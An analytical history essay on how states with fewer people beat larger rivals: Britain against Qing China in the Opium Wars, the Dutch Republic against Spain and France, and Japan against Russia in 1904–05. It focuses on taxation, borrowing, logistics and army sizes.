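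Where the table gives troop numbers for both sides, the Qing had at most about four times as many men as the British, and at Zhenjiang they had only about half as many. The British suffered their heaviest casualties of the four battles at Zhenjiang, where the garrison fought on the walls and in the streets and naval guns were less help. Disease was far more dangerous to the British than any Qing army, and killed more than 400 of them on Zhoushan in the second half of 1840.

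### Ships, guns and muskets

Sailing warships did most of the bombarding. The largest carried more than 70 guns, and their crews fired faster and more accurately than the Qing gunners. Many Qing cannon sat on fixed mounts and couldn't follow a moving ship. China had plenty of cannon, and the British captured more than 500 at Humen alone, without losing a man. But many of the forts had little protection at the back, so landing parties could attack them from behind.

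Steamers greatly extended the range of the sailing ships. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer owned by the East India Company, needed only about six feet of water. It could tow a warship into position when there was no wind and carry troops up creeks that Qing commanders had thought too shallow to need defending. Taking a large fleet up the Yangtze would have been much slower and riskier without steamers.

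The British could move troops along the coast by sea in days, while Qing reinforcements often marched for a month or more. The Qing therefore had to guard every important port at once. A larger army is less of an advantage in such a war, because soldiers stationed at Guangzhou cannot reach Ningbo in time to help defend it.

On land the gap in weapons was narrower. Qing soldiers had bows, spears and matchlocks, which were muskets fired with a smouldering cord. Most British and Indian soldiers had flintlocks, which were quicker to load but useless when wet. In a rainstorm outside Guangzhou in May 1841, thousands of armed villagers surrounded about sixty Indian soldiers whose muskets would no longer fire. The Indians held the villagers off with bayonets until marines arrived with percussion muskets, a newer type that worked in the rain.

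### An army of 800,000

On paper the Qing had about 800,000 soldiers, forty times the largest force Britain sent. Around 200,000 belonged to the Banners, the hereditary army of the Manchus who ruled China, and the rest to the Green Standard Army, which recruited Han Chinese. Vries (2012), in *Public Finance in China and Britain in the Long Eighteenth Century*, reports that many, and probably most, of the men who drew Banner stipends weren't really soldiers, and that China had almost no navy.

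The Green Standard troops were mainly a police force. They guarded prisons, escorted shipments of silver and chased bandits, and many lived in small posts scattered across the countryside. Officers also left missing men on the rolls and pocketed their pay, so some garrisons had only about a quarter of their official strength.

By Sng's figures, Guangdong, Fujian and Zhejiang, the three coastal provinces that saw much of the fighting, had about 169,000 Green Standard soldiers on their rolls in 1821, far more than the 20,000 invaders. Zhejiang's commanders assembled fewer than 10,000 soldiers at Zhenhai, though the province had nearly 37,000 on its rolls. The army also had not grown with the population. Guangdong had three times as many people in 1820 as in 1766 but slightly fewer soldiers than in the 1760s.

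### Was the Qing government rich or poor?

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley says that China's defence budget was twice Britain's but its government revenue was only a fifth of Britain's. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because China would have had to spend ten times as large a share of its revenue on defence as Britain did.

Chinese and British finances are hard to compare mainly because the units differ. The Qing kept their accounts in taels of about 37 grams of silver, while a pound sterling was worth 111 grams. Vries estimates that silver bought about three times as much in China, so a tael there bought roughly as much as a pound did in Britain. The table uses Vries's figures, except for British military spending, which is approximate and covers the peacetime years just before the war.

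| | China | Britain | China as a percentage of Britain, in silver | In purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official revenue, 1840s | 42 million taels | £55 million | 26 | 76 |
| Military spending, about 1840 | 31 million taels | £13 million | 80 | 240 |

Beckley's claims about revenue and defence are both roughly right, but the first holds only when measured in silver and the second only in purchasing power. The change of units explains a factor of about three in the apparent contradiction, and Britain's debts explain another factor of three. Interest on loans from past wars took more than half of Britain's budget, so it spent only about a quarter of its revenue on its forces, while China spent about three-quarters. Over a longer period, from the 1760s to the 1820s, Vries puts Chinese military spending at about 1.8 times Britain's in purchasing power, even though those years include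 Britain's heavy spending on the wars against Napoleon.

China's weakness was therefore that it spread its defence money over far more men, not that Britain outspent it. China budgeted about 39 taels for each soldier on the rolls, while Britain spent nearly £90 on each of its roughly 150,000 soldiers and sailors. A good part of the Chinese money also went to police work or to soldiers who didn't exist.

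The Qing government was much poorer than Britain's relative to its population. In the 1840s, Britain collected about £2 per person and China about a tenth of a tael, roughly a twentieth as much in purchasing power. Legal surcharges may have raised Qing revenue to between 60 and 80 million taels, but Britain still collected at least ten times as much per head. Vries's deliberately high guess is that the Qing government's income from all sources never exceeded 300 million taels before the war, most of which stayed in the provinces. Even that would be less than half as much per head as Britain collected.

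Qing revenue also fell relative to the population. Sng calculates that it would have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685 but only 2.3 percent in 1848. Officials still kept much of what people paid. Vries cites an estimate that in the early 1880s they received more than 120 million taels on top of their regular income, while the government recorded revenue of about 80 million. China had 20,000 to 30,000 civil officials, about as many as Britain, and they worked from a land survey finished in 1582 under the previous dynasty.

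Britain could also borrow heavily. Its national debt passed £800 million in 1821, while the Qing government had never borrowed and normally cut its spending to fit its income. Britain hardly needed loans for a war this small, but decades of borrowing had helped it build the navy it used.

The surplus view explains this case surprisingly poorly. Angus Maddison's estimates put British output per head in 1840 at more than three times China's, but China's total output was still more than four times Britain's. On these figures, Beckley's formula puts China somewhat ahead, and it gives Britain a clear lead only some decades later. If subsistence is set at $400 a year per person in Maddison's dollars, China's surplus in 1840 was about twice Britain's. If the estimates are even roughly right, China had enough to spare, but its government could get hold of very little of it.

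### What the emperor knew

The emperor had to run the war using late and often false reports. Even the most urgent message took about ten days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai. *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China* (Lawson, 2018) introduces a translated chapter excerpt by Mao, a leading Chinese historian of the war, about how the general Yishan reported his defeat at Guangzhou.

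On 26 May 1841, with the city surrounded and his side flying white flags, Yishan sent the emperor a list of victories, including the sinking of a steamship. He then agreed to pay the British six million dollars to leave. In his next report, he wrote that the British had thrown down their weapons, bowed to the city walls and begged to be allowed to trade. He described the ransom as repayment of Chinese merchants' debts. The emperor read this two weeks later and allowed trade to resume. On 28 July, he ordered reinforcements to withdraw. The British captured Xiamen a month later.

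Yishan received gifts and a commendation, and recommended 554 other people for rewards. Lin Zexu and his replacement, Qishan, had been mostly honest, but the emperor exiled Lin and had Qishan sentenced to death. Qishan was later reprieved. According to Lawson, lying was sensible because the court knew so little about British strength that it blamed defeats on cowardice or incompetence, and officials could be executed for negligence. Because officials hid their defeats, the court remained ignorant and kept blaming the next commander.

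Lies don't fully explain the defeat, because the emperor had known for years that his coast was weak. When two British warships forced their way up the river towards Guangzhou in 1834, he called it "laughable and deplorable" that his forts couldn't stop them. Sng argues that the emperor did little about this weakness because he was trying to repair the state's finances. During the war, he even began sending troops home to save money before there was a peace agreement.

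### Britain's Indian army

The population of the United Kingdom understates the manpower Britain drew on. Indian soldiers made up perhaps two-fifths of the British force that fought in China. They came from the army of the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf. Vries puts that army at 230,000 men in 1820, few of them British. It was larger than the regular British army at the start of the Opium War, and Indian taxes paid for it. The Company also supplied the *Nemesis* and other steamers, and it earned a growing share of its Indian revenue from the opium trade that Britain was fighting to protect.

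Britain could use some of British-ruled India's people and money in China, while the Qing couldn't make much use of their own. British-ruled India probably had more than 100 million people, and adding them to Britain's total would reduce China's population lead to about three to one. But that would overstate the forces Britain could send, since it needed most of the Indian army to hold India and was also fighting a disastrous war in Afghanistan. Britain recovered much of the cost of the war from China, because 12 million of the 21 million dollars in the treaty were for the expedition's expenses.

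### Technology, the state and the decision to settle

China had 13 or 15 times Britain's population, but only about four times as many soldiers at Zhenhai and fewer at Zhenjiang. It had lost most of its advantage in numbers before the fighting started, mainly because the Qing state raised few soldiers for its population and couldn't bring them together. Better weapons and training then allowed the British to beat the Qing troops who did arrive. British ships were also part of the reason the Qing couldn't concentrate their forces, so the two causes overlap. Still, the state's weakness seems to explain more of why 400 million people counted for so little, while technology explains more of why Britain lost so few men.

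The war ended when it did because the emperor chose to settle. Nobody in London proposed to conquer China, and 20,000 men couldn't have occupied its interior. The emperor could have moved his court inland and kept fighting, much as Russia's generals had retreated from Napoleon and fought on. But Britain wanted trade, money and an island, and granting these would cost the Qing less than a longer war. They had already spent about 30 million taels on the fighting, and the treaty required them to pay about 15 million.

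A long war would also have been dangerous for the dynasty. The Manchus were a few million people ruling hundreds of millions, and Vries thinks this made them especially careful not to provoke the peasants. Raising taxes or handing out weapons might have set off a revolt, so the low share of Chinese people under arms was partly deliberate. The government had needed eight years, from 1796 to 1804, to put down the White Lotus rebellion.

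### The Taiping Rebellion and the second war

In 1850 a religious movement called the Taiping rebelled in southern China, and in 1853 it captured Nanjing and made it the capital of a rival state. The war lasted until 1864 and killed perhaps 20 million people or more. The Qing didn't settle this time, because the rebels wanted to destroy the dynasty. They let provincial officials raise their own armies and collect a new tax on goods in transit. The best known of these armies, under the scholar-official Zeng Guofan, grew to around 120,000 men. Government revenue had roughly doubled by the 1880s, even though the war had left the country poorer. China evidently had resources in 1840 that its government hadn't tapped, as the extraction view would suggest.

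Britain and France fought the Second Opium War (1856–60) while this rebellion tied down Qing forces. In 1859 a British force tried to storm the Dagu forts, which guarded the river route to Beijing. The Qing general Senggelinqin had rebuilt the forts and blocked the river, and his men killed or wounded more than 400 attackers and sank several gunboats. British technology had improved since 1842, so this defeat is good evidence that a well-prepared Qing garrison could win a battle, at least when the British attacked head-on across mud.

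The allies returned in 1860 with about 18,000 troops, landed further up the coast and took the forts from behind. Their army again included Indian regiments, and the British had hired about 2,500 Chinese labourers in the south to carry supplies. The Taiping had routed the main Qing army outside Nanjing that spring. In October the allies burned the emperor's Summer Palace and entered Beijing, and the Qing accepted their terms.

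### Battleships without a navy

After these defeats, a group of officials began the self-strengthening movement, a programme to acquire Western weapons and learn to make them. They opened a large arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 and a naval shipyard at Fuzhou the following year. In the 1880s China bought two German-built battleships of more than 7,000 tons, each with four 12-inch guns. When Japan went to war with China over Korea in 1894, it had no warship as heavy and only about a tenth of China's population.

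The two fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River that September. China lost five ships and Japan lost none. China's German-built battleships survived many hits, so their armour was as good as promised, but they had very few explosive shells for their big guns. The court had bought no major warships since 1888 and had spent naval funds on rebuilding a palace. Japan had meanwhile bought faster ships with faster-firing guns. Better equipment therefore explains some of Japan's victory at sea, but much less of its success on land, where Port Arthur, a heavily fortified Chinese naval base, fell in about a day.

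China also fought with only part of its forces. Sng sees the transfer of power to the provinces after 1850 as a partial remedy for the problem of size, since a governor could watch his officials more closely than an emperor in Beijing could. But the same change left China with several regional armies and four separate fleets, whose commanders had little reason to risk their ships to help another fleet. The northern fleet stayed away when France destroyed the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, and it fought Japan almost alone in 1894.

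China had to pay Japan 200 million taels, more than two years of government revenue. After what remained of the northern fleet surrendered in February 1895, a Chinese official asked the Japanese to return one of the ships on the grounds that it belonged to the Guangdong squadron and Guangdong had nothing to do with the war.

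## How the Dutch Republic held its own against Spain and France

A country can fight well without much central control, though rivalries among China's own fleets and armies hampered it badly. The Dutch Republic was a federation of seven provinces that each paid their own army units, and five boards ran its navy. It spent much of the seventeenth century at war with Spain or France, which both had far more people.

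| | Population about 1600 | Population about 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 1.5 million | 1.9 million |
| Spain | 8 million | 8 million |
| France | 18–20 million | 21 million |

The figures for Spain leave out the king's other possessions, which included much of Italy, the southern Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium) and an American empire that sent him silver.

The Republic began as a revolt against Philip II of Spain. Philip's troops won eight of the nine land battles between 1568 and 1581, according to Brandon's *The Armed Forces* (2018), but in the 1590s the rebels drove them out of most of the north. Spain recognized Dutch independence in 1648, after a twelve-year truce and another 27 years of war. By then the Dutch had Europe's largest merchant fleet. Louis XIV of France overran much of the country in 1672, but his troops had left most of it by early 1674. In 1688 more than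 400 ships carried William III, the Republic's military commander, to England, where he took the throne. The Republic then fought France in two long coalition wars, the second of which ended for the Dutch in 1713.

### Taxes on beer and bread

Farming and fishing supported the early Dutch economy, as *The Dutch Economy in the Golden Age* explains, and many farmers specialized in cattle and dairy. Dutch ships brought in grain from the Baltic and carried herring, salt and timber around northern Europe. War even helped this trade, because the Dutch navy blockaded the Flemish coast and Amsterdam took over much of Antwerp's business.

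Such an economy is easy to tax. Townspeople buy their food and drink, so a government can collect a small tax on each purchase by watching the mills and breweries. In 1574, Holland, the richest province, took over its towns' excises (taxes on goods sold inside a country) and merged them into one provincial system.

Around 1648 Holland collected nearly 12 million guilders a year from perhaps 900,000 people, or about 13 guilders each. A labourer earned a little under a guilder a day, so the tax came to about two weeks' pay per person, compared with at most three days' pay in the Ottoman Empire. Measured in silver, Holland probably raised two or three times as much per person as the French crown.

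The English traveller Fynes Moryson wrote in 1595 that Dutch taxes were "very burthensome, and they willingly beare them", which he attributed to love of liberty (quoted in 't Hart and van Zanden, *The merits of a financial revolution*, 1997). Feenstra, in *Oorlog, ongelijkheid en overheidsfinanciën*, doubts that independence explains it and gives more weight to economic changes that began in the late Middle Ages. It's also unclear how willing the poor were. Brandon points out that the Republic's rulers preferred excises to taxes on wealth, so poor people paid a larger share of their income than the rich people who set the rates.

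### Lenders who voted on the taxes

Holland could borrow against this revenue. The historian James Tracy traced the system to three steps Holland took in the sixteenth century, when it was still under Habsburg rule (summarized by Marjolein 't Hart in a chapter of *War, State and Development*, Torres Sánchez, 2007). In 1515 Holland's assembly, the Estates, accepted joint responsibility for paying interest on loans. In the 1540s it introduced provincial taxes to cover the interest, and in the 1550s it stopped forcing people to lend.

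The Estates of Holland gave votes to eighteen towns and the nobility. The merchants who ran the towns voted for the taxes, paid them and owned much of the debt, so a default would have cost them and their neighbours money. Local tax receivers sold the loans and paid the interest from the taxes they collected. People could invest as little as 100 guilders, and roughly a third of the buyers were women. By 1650 Holland had about 60,000 creditors, as many as Britain would have a century later.

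Dutch credit was poor at first. Holland stopped paying interest in 1572, and it was still paying 12 percent on new loans in 1590. Gelderblom and Jonker (2011) show in *Public Finance and Economic Growth* that this rate fell to 8.3 percent in 1597, 6.25 percent in 1608 and 4 percent in 1655. England often paid 8 percent before 1688.

The rate of 6.25 percent in 1608 was higher than the rates on Castile's and France's long-term debt. But those rates understate what war cost the Spanish crown, which relied on short-term loans from bankers to pay its armies. These loans commonly cost 10 percent or more, and the crown suspended payment on them eight times between 1557 and 1652.

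Gelderblom and Jonker think historians have given trustworthy institutions too much credit for cheap borrowing, because lenders also need money to spare. Wealth per person in Holland roughly doubled between 1600 and 1650, and merchants ran out of equally profitable ways to invest it. Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude had earlier made a similar point about savings. Holland's debt grew more than fivefold between 1621 and 1648, to 125.5 million guilders, and the increase was about equal to the interest Holland paid over the same years, so lenders as a group were lending their interest back.

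The fall to 4 percent supports this argument, because it came after 1650, when the Dutch economy was slowing and Holland's political system had hardly changed. Good institutions were still necessary, since savers could have sent their money elsewhere if they had expected the Estates to cheat them.

But cheap credit can't explain the whole war with Spain. *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic* contrasts the Republic with European rulers who relied on forced loans and defaults, but about half of what Holland borrowed between 1599 and 1603 came from forced loans. Anyone with at least 2,000 guilders had to lend the province 0.5 percent of their wealth. In 1609, after four decades of fighting, Holland owed only 14.4 million guilders, less than three years' tax revenue. Feenstra thinks historians have exaggerated the role of Holland's credit in the war. This seems right for the years before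 1609, when the rebels secured most of their territory and paid for their campaigns mostly with taxes and some English help. Credit mattered much more after 1621.

### How a lower interest rate pays for more soldiers

A state that has to pay interest on its debt can spend only the rest of its revenue on troops. If it spends all of the rest on them, then

soldiers = (revenue − interest rate × debt) ÷ annual cost of a soldier

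In 1648, Holland had roughly 12 million guilders of revenue and 125 million of debt. Suppose a soldier cost 200 guilders a year.

| Interest rate | Interest per year | Left for the army | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 million | 7 million | 35,000 |
| 6.25% | 7.8 million | 4.2 million | 21,000 |
| 8% | 10 million | 2 million | 10,000 |
| 10% | 12.5 million | nothing | none |

Halving the interest rate from 8 to 4 percent makes the army three and a half times as large, with no change in population or taxes. The table overstates the danger of high rates in one respect, because hardly anyone would lend 125 million guilders to a province that could barely pay the interest. In practice, a state with bad credit has to stop borrowing much sooner, so it has less to spend during the war itself.

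### Hired soldiers, drill and the East India Company

The Republic spent much of the money on foreign manpower. In many years, about half or more of its soldiers came from abroad, especially from Germany, England, Scotland and the French-speaking lands to the south. The Republic could dismiss these men when a war ended. Brandon gives the following numbers.

| | c. 1600 | c. 1625 | c. 1650 | c. 1675 | c. 1700 |
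|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 35,000 | 51,000 | 29,000 | 89,000 | 94,000 |
| Men in the war fleets | 8,000 | 8,500 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

France had eleven times as many people as the Republic in 1700, but at its peak in the 1690s, the French army was probably less than four times as large as the Dutch one. Differences in surplus per person seem to explain most of the gap between these ratios. By Angus Maddison's estimates, France's total output was about five times the Republic's. After subtracting the same $400 per person for subsistence as for China, France's surplus was only a little over three times as large. The close match with the army sizes is partly luck, since both countries also paid for navies and the estimates are rough. But the surplus view fits this case much better than it fit China and Britain in 1840, perhaps because the Dutch state could collect or borrow so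 much of its people's surplus.

Paying soldiers on time mattered as much as hiring them. Spain defaulted in 1575, and the following year its unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp, killing thousands in their own king's city. The attack helped push the southern provinces into a temporary alliance with the rebels. The Dutch paid their troops relatively promptly, and open mutiny became rare in their army. When a province paid late, financiers known as military solicitors lent the companies their pay. Money still ran short at times, as Brandon notes in *The whole art of war is reduced to money*, and between 20 and 40 percent of the soldiers who left the army deserted.

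Regular pay also made training possible. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the army from the 1580s, standardized its weapons and drilled his men constantly. A musket of the time took so long to reload that soldiers were nearly helpless after firing. Maurice's cousin William Louis suggested that the front rank should fire and then walk to the back to reload while the next rank fired, and so on. If reloading takes a minute and there are ten ranks, a rank can fire every six seconds. The manoeuvre works only if frightened men keep their places, which takes months of practice.

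In *The Military Revolution 1560–1660*, the historian Michael Roberts argued that such training led states to keep standing armies, because dismissing soldiers after each campaign would have wasted the money spent training them. It is less clear how much drill helped the Dutch win. Maurice beat a Spanish army at Nieuwpoort in 1600 but retreated without taking Dunkirk, the port he had set out to capture. Most of the war consisted of sieges, in which digging, artillery and supplies mattered more than volleys.

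In Asia, the Dutch funded their military organization with private capital. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) raised about 6.4 million guilders from investors when it was founded in 1602. The Republic gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade in Asia and the right to build forts, raise troops and declare war. The company had about 3,600 European soldiers around 1625 and 10,000 by 1675, and it also used Asian troops. In 1621 it sent 1,900 men to the Banda Islands to enforce its monopoly on nutmeg, and they killed or enslaved several thousand islanders. A small force was enough because the VOC could concentrate its ships and men against one small population at a time. But its capital did little to finance the Republic's wars in Europe.

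### The invasion of 1672

In 1672 France, England and two German prince-bishops attacked the Republic at the same time. The Estates had let the army run down after 1648, and Louis XIV invaded with about 120,000 men. His troops reached Utrecht, in the middle of the country, within weeks.

Dutch credit collapsed at the same time. Holland had financed much of its debt with bills that lenders could cash at short notice. In June, so many lenders demanded their money that the Estates stopped repaying the bills, which fell to as little as 30 percent of their face value. The Estates went back to forced loans, which raised nearly 25 million guilders by 1675, compared with 10 million from voluntary ones. The loans paid for a much larger army, but most of the money came too late to stop the invasion.

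The Dutch stopped the French advance by opening sluices and cutting dikes to flood a strip of land in front of Holland's main cities. The water was too deep to march through safely and too shallow for most boats. When the water froze in December, a French force crossed the ice, but a sudden thaw made it turn back. At sea, Admiral Michiel de Ruyter kept a larger Anglo-French fleet from landing troops.

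Allies then forced the French to leave. The Holy Roman Emperor and Spain joined the Dutch side because they feared Louis more than the Republic, and in late 1673 Dutch and imperial troops took Bonn, which threatened the French supply route. England made peace the next year. Spain had also fought other enemies during its long war with the Dutch, including France after 1635 and rebels in Portugal and Catalonia after 1640. Neither Spain nor France used its full strength against the Dutch alone for long. Population ratios therefore exaggerate what the Republic had to overcome, and its success is weaker evidence that money can replace people than it first appears.

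### Why larger states overtook it

Holland's debt was nearly 300 million guilders by 1713, more than fourteen times its annual tax revenue. At 4 percent, the interest would have taken more than half of that revenue, about the same share as in 1648, when Holland's economy was still growing and its interest rate could still fall. By 1713 neither was true. The Estates had begun taxing the interest on their own bonds. The tax was 2 percent of face value, half of what a 4 percent bond paid. Bond prices fell to about 75 percent of face value, and Holland had to exempt new loans from the tax to find buyers. The Republic's central government suspended payments in 1715.

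England had meanwhile adopted several Dutch methods. It introduced excises in 1643 and began setting aside tax revenue for particular loans in the 1660s, although it defaulted in 1672. After William III took the throne, Parliament guaranteed the national debt, and investors founded the Bank of England in 1694 to lend to the government. England had about 5 million people, nearly three times as many as the Republic. It could pay its creditors with taxes from the whole country, whereas Holland couldn't use taxes from the other Dutch provinces to pay its own. When the two countries combined their fleets against France in 1689, they agreed that England would supply five ships for every three Dutch ones. Dutch investors also lent to England as it overtook the Republic, and by one disputed estimate they later held about 15 percent of Britain's public debt.

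This looks like good evidence that population matters in the long run. A small country can gain a large advantage from better methods, but it can't easily keep them secret, and once a larger country uses them too, its size gives it the advantage. Kugler and Tammen argue similarly about convergence in income.

Copying was much harder than this suggests. Gelderblom and Jonker argue that the Dutch methods William brought to England didn't work well there, and that Britain had to develop its own system. They add that few other European countries adopted British methods even in the nineteenth century. France had about four times England's population in 1700, yet it borrowed on worse terms than Britain and lost most of their wars over the next century. Population seems to have decided the contest between the Dutch and the English because both could tax and borrow effectively, but it didn't decide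 the one between Britain and France.

Size alone doesn't explain the Republic's decline, either. Its people were still among the richest in Europe in the eighteenth century, but any of the eighteen voting towns in Holland could hold up a loan or a new tax. In 1788, when the government urgently needed money for its troops and navy, Amsterdam agreed to a loan only if part of it went to the failing Dutch East India Company. The company received 21 million of the 57 million guilders. Dutch forces offered no serious resistance when France invaded again in 1795.

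## How Japan defeated the more populous Russian Empire in 1904–1905

Russia had no other enemy to fight in 1904, unlike Spain and France in their wars with the Dutch. But when its war with Japan began, less than a tenth of its army was within reach of the fighting. Most of the rest was in Europe, at the other end of a railway more than 5,000 miles long.

Japan and Russia fought over Korea and Manchuria, the north-eastern part of China. Japan had taken Port Arthur, on the Manchurian coast, from China in 1895. Russia, France and Germany made Japan give it back, and Russia then leased the port itself. After talks about dividing the region failed, Japanese destroyers attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur on the night of 8 February 1904. Britain had signed an alliance with Japan in 1902 that committed it to fight if any other country joined Russia, and none did.

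The output and CINC figures in the table come from *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023). The army sizes come from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

| | Russian Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 143 million | about 47 million |
| Total output (Japan = 1) | 2.5 | 1 |
| CINC score | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Peacetime army | 1.1 million | 190,000 |
| Part of that army already in East Asia when the war began | about 100,000 | all 190,000 |

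Beckley's formula also predicts the wrong winner for this war. Russia had three times Japan's population and 2.5 times its output, so Russia's score was about twice Japan's (2.5² ÷ 3 ≈ 2.1).

### From trains per day to troops per month

Aleksei Kuropatkin was Russia's war minister until February 1904 and then its commander in Manchuria. In *The Russian Army and the Japanese War* (1909), he blamed the railway for much of the defeat. He had an obvious motive to deflect blame from himself, but his figures are detailed and similar to those in other histories of the railway.

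The line had a single track, so trains could pass each other only at sidings. Engines were scarce east of Lake Baikal, and many of the rivers that supplied their water froze solid in winter. At first the line could carry only three military trains a day, which had to bring food and ammunition as well as men. The journey took 40 to 50 days.

The railway also had a gap at Lake Baikal, because Russia hadn't finished the track around the southern shore. Ferries normally carried the wagons across, but ice had stopped them in late January. Soldiers marched 29 miles over the frozen lake in a day, with one small sledge to carry the kit of every four men. The transport minister, Prince Khilkov, laid rails on the ice, and by mid-March horses had hauled 65 dismantled locomotives and 1,600 wagons to the other side. Trains couldn't run straight through until the line around the lake opened in late September.

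Kuropatkin thought that one more train a day from the start of the war would have brought him two more army corps by late August. That is about 200 trains for roughly 60,000 men, or 300 men per train, because a corps also brings guns, horses and wagons. So

men arriving per month = troop trains per day × 30 × 300

| | Military trains per day | Trains carrying troops | Men per month |
|---|---|---|---|
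| February 1904 | 3 | 2 | 18,000 |
| November 1904 | 9 | 5.5 | 50,000 |
| Summer 1905 | 12 | 8 | 72,000 |

Kuropatkin gives the number of troop trains for November. The other two rows assume that a third of the trains carried supplies.

Between mid-May and mid-October 1904, Kuropatkin's army lost over 100,000 men to wounds, death and sickness, or about 20,000 a month. At its original capacity, the railway couldn't have replaced even those losses. In practice the trains mostly brought new units, and existing units received only 21,000 replacements in those five months.

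Japan sent its army by sea. Russian intelligence estimated that Japan could assemble 268,000 tons of shipping in two weeks, and that a division needed 20,000 tons for a crossing of under two days. By these estimates, Japan could carry all thirteen of its regular divisions at once. The table gives commonly cited troop strengths for five battles and for the whole theatre at its peak.

| | Russian troops | Japanese troops | Russians per Japanese |
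|---|---|---|---|
| Yalu River, May 1904 | 25,000 | 42,000 | 0.6 |
| Tashihchiao, July 1904 | 60,000 | 64,000 | 0.9 |
| Liaoyang, August–September 1904 | 158,000 | 125,000 | 1.3 |
| Sha Ho, October 1904 | 210,000–220,000 | 120,000–170,000 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Mukden, February–March 1905 | 292,000 | 250,000 | 1.2 |
| Whole theatre, 1905 | 900,000–1 million | 650,000 | 1.4–1.5 |

Russian troops in Manchuria outnumbered Japanese troops from late summer 1904, but never by close to three to one. The railway limited how many troops Russia could send, and Russia also kept its best troops on its western borders because it feared an attack in Europe. Three of the first five corps it sent east consisted of reserve divisions, and many of the older reservists had never handled the army's current rifle.

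### What Japan had built since 1868

In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogunate in the name of Emperor Meiji. Within a few years they had abolished the more than 260 domains held by lords and put the whole country under one government. They could build on an existing state, since the shogunate had already taxed its people more heavily than the Qing taxed theirs.

In 1873 the new government replaced the lords' share of the rice harvest with a cash land tax. Officials assessed the value of each plot, and its owner owed 3 percent of that value every year. This gave the government a predictable income, but a farmer now owed the same amount after a bad harvest as after a good one. The government cut the rate to 2.5 percent in 1877 after riots. The land tax still supplied most of the government's tax revenue until the 1890s.

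Conscription also began in 1873. Conscripts went into a reserve after their service, so an army of 190,000 could grow quickly in wartime. The government set up a general staff on the Prussian model in 1878 to plan campaigns, and a German major, Jakob Meckel, taught at the staff college in the 1880s. According to Kuropatkin, Japan could mobilize its troops in three or four days, and each regiment had a depot battalion at home that kept sending it trained replacements. Russian planners had counted the regular divisions but overlooked the reserve units.

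A law of 1872 made elementary schooling compulsory in Japan, though attendance took decades to catch up. By the time of the war, Japan had 4.3 million children in elementary schools and Russia had 4.2 million, according to a period text reprinted in *Facts of Interest About Russia and Japan* (Eclectic Library, 2020). Relative to population, Japan had nearly three times as many.

Japan's navy depended on foreign industry. British yards had built all six of its battleships, and the money China paid after its defeat in 1895 covered much of the cost. By Kuropatkin's figures, Japan's military budget rose from a little over £2 million a year before 1896 to £13.3 million in 1900.

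Foreigners also lent Japan almost half the cost of the war. The banker Takahashi Korekiyo sold £82 million of war bonds, mainly in London and New York (Smethurst, *Takahashi Korekiyo, the Rothschilds and the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1907*). Jacob Schiff, a New York banker who wanted to help Russia's Jews, underwrote half of the first issue in May 1904. The terms were poor at first. Japan received £90 for every £100 it had to repay seven years later and paid 6 percent a year on the full £100, an effective rate of about 8 percent. A second loan that autumn cost about 8.6 percent. The nominal rate on new loans fell to 4.5 percent in 1905, when Japan was winning, so its good credit was partly a result of its victories.

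### Port Arthur, Mukden and Tsushima

Japan had to control the sea to supply its army. Russia had seven battleships in the Far East to Japan's six, but its fleet was divided. The battleships were at Port Arthur, while most of the armoured cruisers were at Vladivostok, on the other side of Korea. Japan's surprise attack damaged several Russian ships, and the Japanese fleet kept most of the rest in port.

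The Japanese Third Army, under General Nogi Maresuke, besieged Port Arthur from the end of July. His first general assault, in August, failed with the loss of at least 16,000 men. In early December his troops took a hill from which observers could direct artillery fire onto the harbour, and the guns sank nearly all the remaining battleships. The garrison surrendered on 2 January 1905. Weapons and Warfare's *The Manchurian Campaign* puts Japanese casualties in the siege at more than 59,000.

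Nogi's army then joined the others for the Battle of Mukden, which lasted about three weeks. The Japanese got around the Russian flank and took the city, but most of the Russian army escaped. Japan had 70,000 casualties and Russia nearly 90,000. But the Russian total included about 29,000 missing, mostly prisoners, and almost twice as many Japanese as Russians were killed.

Russia had meanwhile sent its Baltic Fleet halfway around the world. It arrived in May 1905 with eight battleships to Japan's four, but it was short of supplies and its crews were demoralized, and Japan had far more cruisers and torpedo boats. In the Tsushima Strait, Admiral Togo Heihachiro's fleet sank or captured most of the Russian ships and killed about 5,000 men. 1914-1918-online's *Russo-Japanese War* gives Japan's losses as three torpedo boats and 700 men killed or wounded. Under Lanchester's square law, Russia's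 fifteen battleships would have had twice the fighting strength in one fleet that they had in separate fleets of seven and eight.

### Would Russia have won a longer war?

After Mukden, Japan's generals wanted peace. They were short of officers and ammunition, and they couldn't supply an advance on Harbin, the railway junction about 250 miles further north. On 23 March the chief of the general staff, Yamagata Aritomo, asked the cabinet to end the war by diplomacy. Kodama Gentaro, chief of staff in Manchuria, called the vice chief of staff in Tokyo a fool for starting a fire without knowing how to put it out. Hirano notes in *Political Strategies toward Ending the Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese Wars* that Japan had in fact gone to war without a settled plan for ending it.

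A shortage of money is a more doubtful explanation for Japan's wish to stop fighting. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *War and the Finance Domain* (2021) argues that Japan's finances left it unable to continue the war and at risk of default. But Takahashi sold large bond issues in April and July 1905. Lenders might have become more cautious if they had expected another year of war, but Japan seems to have been closer to running out of trained officers than of credit.

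Russia's army was still growing, but its government was in danger. In January 1905 soldiers in St Petersburg fired on demonstrators, and strikes, peasant revolts and mutinies followed. After Tsushima, Japan secretly asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate. Under the Treaty of Portsmouth, signed on 5 September, Russia accepted Japan's dominance in Korea and gave up Port Arthur, the railway in southern Manchuria and the southern half of Sakhalin. Russia paid no indemnity, and crowds in Tokyo rioted in protest.

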